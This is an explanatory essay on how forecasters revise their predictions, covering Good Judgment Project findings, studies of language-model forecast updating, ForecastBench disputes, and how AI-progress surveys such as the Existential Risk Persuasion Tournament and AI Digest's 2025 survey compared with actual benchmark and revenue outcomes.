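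Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose power in Syria by a certain date. She later enters 25% again, then moves to 45%, and finally drops to 9%. She has made three different forecasts and restated one, and her average step is (20 + 36) / 2 = 28 percentage points. The typical participant made about two forecasts per question (the first and a single revision), with an average step of 20 points.

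To keep a lucky question from making a habit look better than it was, the researchers measured each person's habits on a random half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half, and repeated the split 50 times. They then sorted people into four groups by whether they were above or below the median in how often they revised and in how large their revisions were. The groups' Brier scores are on the doubled scale, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

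| Revisions | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Calibration error is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separated the events that happened from those that didn't, and higher is better. The Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination, plus a constant for the difficulty of the questions. Discrimination accounts for 0.119 of the 0.140-point difference in Brier score between the best group and the worst. So the best group scored better mainly because it could better tell which events were more likely, and better calibration contributed only a little.

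Forecasters who restated their old forecasts more often were slightly less accurate. Someone who did so for 37% of her forecasts would have a predicted score of 0.37, slightly worse than the 0.35 predicted for someone who did so for 1%. How often people restated a forecast was also unrelated to how much they changed one when they revised it, so they seem to decide whether to revise separately from how much to revise.

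Superforecasters fit the pattern of frequent, small revisions. After they joined their teams, they made 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main sample, and their average step was 11 points instead of 20. Among the 175 superforecasters in the data, small steps predicted accuracy about as strongly as in the main sample. The link between frequency and accuracy was weaker, perhaps because a fifth revision adds less than a second, and could have been due to chance.

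### Why "make small updates" is the wrong lesson

Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that forecasters should move in smaller steps. When they scored first and last forecasts separately, people who took small steps had much better first forecasts but only slightly better last ones. In the final third of the time a question was open, step size no longer predicted accuracy. People who took small steps were mostly close to the right answer from the start, and they seem to have known they were close. Frequent revisers' first forecasts were no better than other people's, but their last forecasts were clearly better.

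Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives an example from Kansas. Superforecasters gave the Democrat, who won, a 52% chance eight days before the election and 55% on the eve of the vote. Prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, implied 38% and then 53%. The market's revision was five times as large because it had started further from the outcome. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and chose the example, so this one race is only an illustration.

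The researchers also tested smaller steps directly by recalculating every forecaster's record with steps up to 30% smaller or larger than the real ones. The Assad forecaster, who went from 25% to 45% to 9%, would have gone from 25% to 39% to 13.8% with the smallest steps, and from 25% to 51% to 4.2% with the largest. They then scored each person's last forecast on each question.

Shrinking everyone's revisions made the scores up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved the scores, but only by 0.3% on average. Larger revisions would have improved the scores of 65% of forecasters, and smaller ones the scores of 25%. Even forecasters who already made small revisions would have scored slightly better with larger ones.

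Yet the same data also show too much movement. Atanasov and colleagues applied Augenblick and Rabin's test of volatility and found that movement exceeded the Bayesian amount by an average of 0.074 for people who took large steps and 0.006, barely distinguishable from zero, for people who took small steps.

Both findings can be true because the simulation scored only the last forecast, while the volatility test counts every step. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, jumps to 80% after an exciting report, and drops to 30% when the report turns out to be wrong. The event then doesn't happen. Including the final drop to zero, her movement is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.43, compared with an expected 0.25. With steps 30% larger, she would have gone to 89% and then 24%, and her movement would have been 0.63. But her last forecast would have been better, since 24% is closer to zero than 30%, so she reacted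 too little to the correction even though she had overreacted to the first report.

A poor first forecast can have the same effect without any overreaction to news. Suppose a forecaster starts at 90% on questions where the right figure is 60%, and later moves to 70%. Her starting uncertainty is 0.09, but her movement will average 0.29 by the time the questions resolve, even though a larger correction would have improved her forecasts.

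Atanasov and colleagues conclude that underreaction was a bigger threat to accuracy than overreaction. The simulation supports this for last forecasts but not for the whole time a question was open. The volatility figures combine early and late steps, so they can't show whether forecasters, like the sports bettors, moved too much early on and too little later.

### What the training changed

People who make small revisions may differ from others in many ways, and in the tournament they scored higher on tests of reasoning. The training is better evidence about causes because the project assigned it at random to about half the participants. It took roughly an hour and improved accuracy by 8% to 10% in each season. Trained forecasters made revisions that were 12% smaller on average. They also revised 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

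In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov explains that the training taught forecasters to begin with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. Before judging a US presidential race, for instance, a forecaster can count how many of the last ten leaders in mid-October went on to win. The training also taught them to average conflicting sources, such as two polls with different leaders, where most people would pick the poll they prefer. Atanasov says nobody told them to take smaller steps, but both habits should improve the first forecast and reduce the weight of any single piece of news.

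The researchers estimated that smaller steps accounted for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 55%. More frequent revision accounted for 17%, with an interval that included zero. These shares are less certain than the training's overall effect, because the project randomised the training but not the size of anyone's steps. If the training improved first forecasts, it would have both raised accuracy and shrunk the later steps, and the estimate for smaller steps would include part of that gain.

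### Questions with large shifts

Much of the information in the tournament was subtle, such as a change in public mood or a new economic figure. Atanasov and colleagues say their results may not hold where large shifts are far more common, as in professional sports, where one event can change a whole season, or drug trials, where a few announcements settle most of the question. Massey and Wu's participants had underreacted most clearly where large shifts were common.

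Step size depends heavily on how the news arrives. If a Bayesian starts at 30%, the squares of her changes should add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average by the time the question resolves. If the news comes in pieces that each justify a ten-point move, she will need 21 steps on average, because each adds 0.1² = 0.01. If one announcement settles the question, she should stay at 30% until that day and then move up 70 points or down 30. That jump will average 42 points, even though she has made no mistake.

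The researchers doubt that this explains their results, since the questions covered upheavals such as the Arab Spring and the Greek debt crisis. But according to their appendix, timing mattered and the outcome was no change for 73% of the questions. A forecaster who starts with a low probability of change on such questions and gradually lowers it as the deadline approaches will score well with small revisions. On the remaining questions, the link between small revisions and accuracy was about a third as strong and not statistically significant. Only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them, however, so the data can't rule out a moderate link there.

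Some AI questions resemble drug trials. Whether any model will pass a certain score by December may depend on two or three releases. Measures of AI can also change a lot from one reading to the next. The forecasting site Metaculus has compared a team of AI forecasting bots with a team of its professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie. It was −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in four successive quarters up to mid-2025. The next figure he gives, for spring 2026, is −1.25, and the summer figure is −0.26.

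Someone who had adjusted her view a little each quarter until mid-2025 would have expected the bots to stay well behind. The spring result justified a large revision, even though good forecasters usually make small ones. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such a revision. Its author had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and he now thinks they are close. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he is not a neutral judge.

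Starting from a base rate and returning to the question often are the habits that transfer most easily to forecasting AI. But the evidence for even these habits comes only from questions that mostly closed within months, while the arrival of an AI capability may be decades away.

### How language models revise

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, also produce forecasts that researchers can score. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) introduces EvolveCast, a test of how these models react to news. It pairs 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news articles from the time, in 1,613 combinations. A model answers each question first without an article, then again with an article's title and headline. The researchers compare the change in the model's confidence with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

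Yuan and colleagues sorted the changes into up, down and no change. When the six models stated probabilities, they agreed with the crowd between 22% and 35% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. When asked only for the direction, the best model's agreement rose from 34% to almost 49%, so it could often tell whether the news made an outcome more or less likely without turning that into a sensible number. Supplying all the news since the question opened made the two larger reasoning models worse. The researchers conclude that models tend to revise too little.

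The test is rather crude, however. The models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a move of three or four percentage points. In the main condition, the crowd had seen everything published since the question opened, while the model saw one headline. All six models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

On other tasks, by contrast, models can overreact to new data. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) had Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, predict the next value in a series of numbers for 40 rounds. The model overreacted to the latest value under all six conditions tested, and most strongly when each value was least useful for predicting the next. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gave a similar task to models of different sizes. The larger ones made mostly rational forecasts, and the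 smaller ones shared the human bias.

Researchers can also test a model's revisions without comparing them with a crowd's. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the rule that a Bayesian cannot predict the direction of her own next revision. If a model tends to raise its high probabilities and lower its low ones, it is entrenching its initial views. The opposite tendency suggests overreaction, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found it in every model tested. While searching for the best combination of ingredients and conditions, the models gave new results too much weight relative to what they already knew.

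The models may react too little to a headline and too much to a new number, much as Fan and colleagues' participants underreacted when inferring a cause and overreacted when forecasting the next value. But the model studies differed in both the models and the tasks they used, and either difference could explain the contrast.

### ForecastBench and its critics

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), tests whether language models forecast as well as the best people. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets. For these, forecasters also see the site's probability, or price, from ten days before their forecasts are due.

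In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test comparing its accuracy with that of superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal skill but do not prove it. The institute added that its last superforecaster predictions dated from 2024 and that the statistical method linking them to newer questions was becoming less reliable.

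Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts very little. The comparison therefore mainly tests the quality of a single forecast, leaving out the teamwork and most of the revision that distinguished superforecasters in the tournament. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but FRI accepts that the human baseline is old and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

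Good Judgment also suspects that some systems merely copy the market. An earlier FRI analysis found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined this using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. On ForecastBench's 100-point index, where higher is better, a forecaster who repeated the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

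ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have done better by submitting the price unchanged, so on balance their adjustments made a good starting forecast worse. Human forecasters had the same prices available, and Dominus points out that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying.

He also found that the superforecasters' leaderboard score on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made all their forecasts on one day in July 2024. The score fell because the pool of questions had become harder, and the index rescales everyone's score accordingly. A reader who took the fall as evidence that people were losing ground to AI would have revised their view because of a change in the scoring.

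Good Judgment argues that a system tied to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards the view that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is again the company's own example, and a case where the market moved correctly and the superforecasters were too slow would count against its argument.

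Live contests avoid the problem of an old baseline. In the summer 2026 comparison that Wilson reports, the professionals' lead over the bots was far too small to distinguish from chance. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time that September, according to the Hindustan Times. These results don't settle how AI compares with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that Metaculus's professionals are a different group, and calls for a contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time under the same rules.

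Good scores on ordinary questions also don't show that AI can estimate conditional probabilities, the part of the feedback loop that people find hardest. The forecaster in the June example needed two of them, one for each possible future, before she could use the test result to revise her forecast about 2035. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that about a year earlier, AI systems tested by FRI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts its author spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

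## Two forecasting surveys checked against AI results

The Good Judgment Project's questions were mostly about world affairs. Two later surveys were about AI, and enough of their questions have resolved to compare the forecasts with what happened. The first dates from 2022 and includes questions that run to 2100. In the second, people made predictions around the end of 2024 about the year 2025.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

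The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and it rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views would change each other's minds. They mostly didn't on the risk of human extinction from AI, and after months of debate the experts' estimates were still much higher than the superforecasters'.

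By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Some were about AI, including its scores on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. For these four results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

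| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts, but overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

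The experts were further off on both climate questions. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in the technology they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate. This is only a possibility, because there were so few questions and the experts in the two fields were largely different people.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain.

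However, individual forecasters failed to beat two rules that need no judgment, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The institute partly attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

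A trend gives forecasters a starting point, much as base rates do in Good Judgment's training. It helps less with questions like the Olympiad medal, because no AI system had won one by 2022 and there was no series of results to extend.

### How much the four AI results count

Suppose someone starts out undecided between the experts' picture of AI progress and the superforecasters'. If she treats the four results as independent, she can multiply the ratios in the table to get about 65, which makes her more than 98% confident in the experts' picture. If she treats them as a single observation and compares the average probabilities, the ratio is about 2.5 and her confidence rises only to 72%.

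Applying Bayes's rule requires the probability each group would have given to all four results occurring. If the results were independent, the experts' figures imply a joint probability of 0.2%, and the superforecasters' figures imply 0.003%. But the published figures are for each result separately, so they don't show how much a forecaster who had just learned of one result would have raised her probability for the next.

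A model with invented numbers shows why this matters. In the model, both groups agree that each of the four results has an 80% chance if AI advances rapidly in all areas and a 2% chance if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely rapid progress is: the experts say 29% and the superforecasters 10%. Each result therefore has a probability of 24.6% for the experts and 9.8% for the superforecasters, almost exactly the averages in the tournament. The results then arrive one at a time, and both groups update correctly after each.

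| Result | Experts' probability just before | Superforecasters' probability just before | Ratio | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.6% | 9.8% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 75.5% | 65.7% | 1.15 | 2.9 |
| Third | 79.9% | 79.6% | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| Fourth | 80.0% | 80.0% | 1.00 | 2.9 |

After the first result, both groups think rapid progress is likely, so they expect the other results. The second result adds a little and the last two add almost nothing. The total can never exceed 29/10, or 2.9, because the results can show only whether progress is rapid, and the groups disagree about nothing else. A ratio of 65 to 1 would be justified only if the groups had disagreed separately about each test.

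So the choice between 65 and 2.5 depends on whether the four results had a common cause, and there is good evidence that they largely did. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an index that combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks into one number for each model. That number predicts the model's scores on individual benchmarks well.

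The evidence isn't conclusive, because scores can rise and fall together across models even if forecasters have separate reasons for doubting each test, and an Olympiad medal may require something that a multiple-choice exam doesn't. Still, a ratio of 3 or 4 is much easier to defend than 65. The correct ratio would have been 8.6/2.3, or 3.7, if the medal, which both groups thought the least likely result, had guaranteed the other three.

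Even that ratio applies only to a narrow claim about AI tests. When the other 34 questions are included, the two groups forecast almost equally well. The ratio also compares only two views, both of which were poor. Someone who had given each AI result an 80% chance would have done better than either group.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute hoped that short-term accuracy would help show whose long-term forecasts deserve trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving extra weight to the most accurate participants would therefore produce much the same risk estimates as weighting everyone equally.

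This is the tournament's most important result for anyone using proxy questions, but it has limits. The institute could compare accuracy only with opinions about 2100, because nobody knows the right answers yet. The accuracy scores are also noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero. They are based on 38 questions, many of which a person could get right by predicting no change, so they don't separate skilled forecasters well from lucky ones. The scores also combine questions on topics as different as hydrogen prices and AI tests, which could hide a link between forecasting AI well and holding a particular view of its risks.

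Another, simpler explanation is that two people can predict the same test scores for 2025 and still disagree about whether a very capable AI system would be dangerous. In that case, resolving more benchmark questions won't bring their views together, because those questions don't cover the point they disagree on.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts' view by 9 to 1. Both groups expect a "no", which would favour the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, and so would be almost no help in judging whose forecast was better. The institute will also count public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups predicted about two, so the result will test both forecasts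 without favouring either group.

### The expert panel's revisions in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, and the institute compares their answers with the public's.

In a survey in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

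A reader's comment below the post makes the result look less dramatic. The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous four best models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves one such problem in five on average would have a 16% chance of solving at least five out of 15. The question also counts only the highest score that any model achieves, which favors lucky results. The experts' forecast was certainly too low for the question as worded, but their view of AI programming may have been less wrong than the scores suggest.

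In April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey, held nine months earlier, about how important AI will have been by 2040. The answers use a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and level 10 is for something comparable to the rise of humans.

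| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. The level that superforecasters most often picked as most likely rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026.

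Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The average rose even though almost as many people made a large revision down as up. People who read the same nine months of news evidently disagreed about what it implied for 2040.

The same survey asked about the 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the estimates. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

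On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Its time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast for the whole year. The experts' forecast would be right only if the record rose by just 18 minutes in the remaining seven months.

The experts' forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the record would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert put the even-odds date at 2030 and the median superforecaster put it at 2028. Medians from two separate questions don't have to agree exactly, and some experts may have expected progress to slow. Still, a gap of more than two years suggests that many panelists didn't work out what one answer implied for the other.

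LEAP's forecasts for AGI are much further out. The institute defines AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because those dates assume agreement before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, half of the 80%. Superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group about AI in 2022, gave a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047.

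Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, reported a 28% chance of a scenario in which AI progresses slowly. A reader pointed out that the survey question was which of three scenarios would best match reality. A future that fell between two scenarios would count toward the nearer one, so 28% is not the probability that the slow scenario will come true as written. The institute agreed to correct the wording.

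The experts' forecasts of catastrophe remain low. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their probability of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If none occurs by 2030, that will be only very weak evidence for their forecast over one of 5%, because the two forecasts gave that outcome probabilities of 99.7% and 95%, a ratio of about 1.05 to 1.

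The institute has also begun to publish forecasts in which a group of language models estimates catastrophic risks. It can update these far more often than forecasts from a panel of people, but that doesn't make them easier to score.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

The second survey avoided the long wait by asking only about the coming year. AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions and an interim check in May. Epoch AI analysed the final results.

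The respondents were not typical of experts or of the public. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

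Five questions were about the best score by the end of 2025, each on a different benchmark. RE-Bench has machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code's performance and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real Python projects, Cybench has hacking-competition tasks, OSWorld has simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath has very difficult mathematics problems. Two more questions were about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

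| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change as a share of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
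| Public concern | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

Respondents predicted benchmark results better than they predicted revenue and public concern. Even their worst benchmark forecast, on Cybench, was off by a smaller share of the actual change than their revenue forecast. They expected the figure for public concern to rise fivefold, but it rose by about two-thirds.

Some respondents also gave an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and these intervals show the same pattern. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of them contained the outcome, compared with 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. But the 111 revenue intervals are not independent tests of calibration, because they were all checked against the same outcome. If the companies had earned a little less, many of the intervals that missed would have contained the revenue figure.

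Epoch AI suggests that respondents had better data to extrapolate for benchmarks than for real-world effects. It has also examined why the revenue forecast was so low. One reason is that the starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December, the correct figure for OpenAI and Anthropic together was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times from the starting figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. Many respondents also wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times.

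Epoch AI doubts another explanation, that respondents confused annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) with total revenue for 2025. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the 2025 total.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the danger from its own models. The company used four levels: low, medium, high and critical.

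| Type of risk | Level in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Reached |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High | 30% | Reached |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Reached |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to end without a clear answer. Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old criteria. The average Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but it improves to 0.14 if this question is left out.

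Under the rule, a model could reach the high level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving real help to someone with only basic training. Some respondents seem to have concentrated on the first route. Many argued that a truly new threat was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they didn't expect the help to novices. When either route is enough for a "yes", a good argument against one shouldn't lower the probability very far.

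### Reactions to o3 and the link to longer forecasts

Around 20 December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual 40.7%, while the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high.

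Epoch AI regards this as slight over-updating, and the analyst who wrote its account admits to the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected the score to pass 50% clearly by the end of the year, and thought 75% was not unreasonable. Yet the people who reacted too strongly to o3 still ended up closer to the outcome than those who had answered without knowing about it. (These were mostly different people, so the comparison doesn't show how any one person revised.)

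The announced score also gave respondents too high a starting point. The 25% came from OpenAI's own tests, but o3 scored no more than 18.7% on Epoch AI's tests, which decided the question. A respondent could therefore have weighed the news correctly and still forecast too high a score.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the five benchmarks than those who expected them later. The later group scored slightly higher, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on course for 2030. As with the tournament, the difficulty is that respondents with later dates predicted the benchmarks about as well, so the benchmarks give hardly any reason to prefer 2030.

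Epoch AI compares two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland expects AGI much sooner than Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. An important part of their disagreement is how much rising benchmark scores show about progress towards it. RE-Bench, for example, was designed to measure the automation of AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while a researcher at an AI company may work on several problems at once in a program with millions of lines of code. A high score can therefore be accurate but of little help in predicting when AI will automate research.

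### A faulty yardstick

Respondents clearly overestimated progress on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where they forecast 88% and the actual score was 80.9%. They had sensible reasons to expect a high score. AI companies often advertised their results on it, models that reason at length before answering were good at this type of work, and scores tend to rise quickly once models can solve half of a benchmark's problems. The scenario AI 2027 also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* called that progress surprisingly slow.

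Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to 80%. Other analyses put the share of faulty problems between 5% and 10%, and models had between them solved 87% of the problems. Epoch AI thought that models might fail on some problems or that the shortfall might be due to chance, and advised against concluding much from it.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly but could not guess what the faulty tests required would have scored at most about 84%. The median forecast of 88% was above that maximum, and the actual score was only three points below it.

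The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. If models had collectively solved about 435 problems, and at most 418 problems had sound tests, then the models must have passed at least about 17 with faulty tests. They could have done this by knowing the expected solution from training, or by luck.

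The bad tests and the leaked problems distort the score in opposite directions, so nobody knows exactly what the best models would have scored on a sound version. Someone who took the seven-point shortfall as a sign that AI programming was slowing down would have been revising their forecast because of the benchmark's faults. But if models had scored 88%, the forecast would have looked excellent, even though the models might have earned part of that score by remembering leaked problems.

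In Bayes's rule, such doubts lower the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster thinks a benchmark score below 85% has a 60% chance if progress in programming is slowing and a 20% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 3. She then learns that the benchmark may have a ceiling of about 84%, and raises those chances to 95% and 90%. The ratio falls to 1.06, so the same score is now only weak evidence that progress is slowing.

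Other benchmarks in the survey had smaller problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth rely on live websites, so scores from different months are hard to compare. The final RE-Bench score covered five of the seven tasks, and two leading models had not taken the test. Some respondents had forecast scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum. For Cybench, AI Digest gave respondents a starting score of 35% without knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had known that, their forecasts might have missed by less than 20 points.

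### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026 that closed on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. Its questions run to the end of December, so respondents have no final scores yet. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, has published two early checks of her 2026 forecasts.

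On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. The record was then about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Within two months of her original prediction, Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

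If her January forecast was a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it gave only about a 1% chance of anything above 100 hours. Revising that to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 99. METR's estimate could hardly provide that by itself, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cotra didn't take the estimate literally, and she had other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and AI agents had written large, precisely specified programs that would take a person weeks. She also argued that people can divide a month's work into parts much more easily than an hour's, so agents that manage long tasks might soon manage far longer ones. Either her January range was too narrow or her revision went too far. It may be hard to tell which, because she doubts METR can build tasks long enough to find out.

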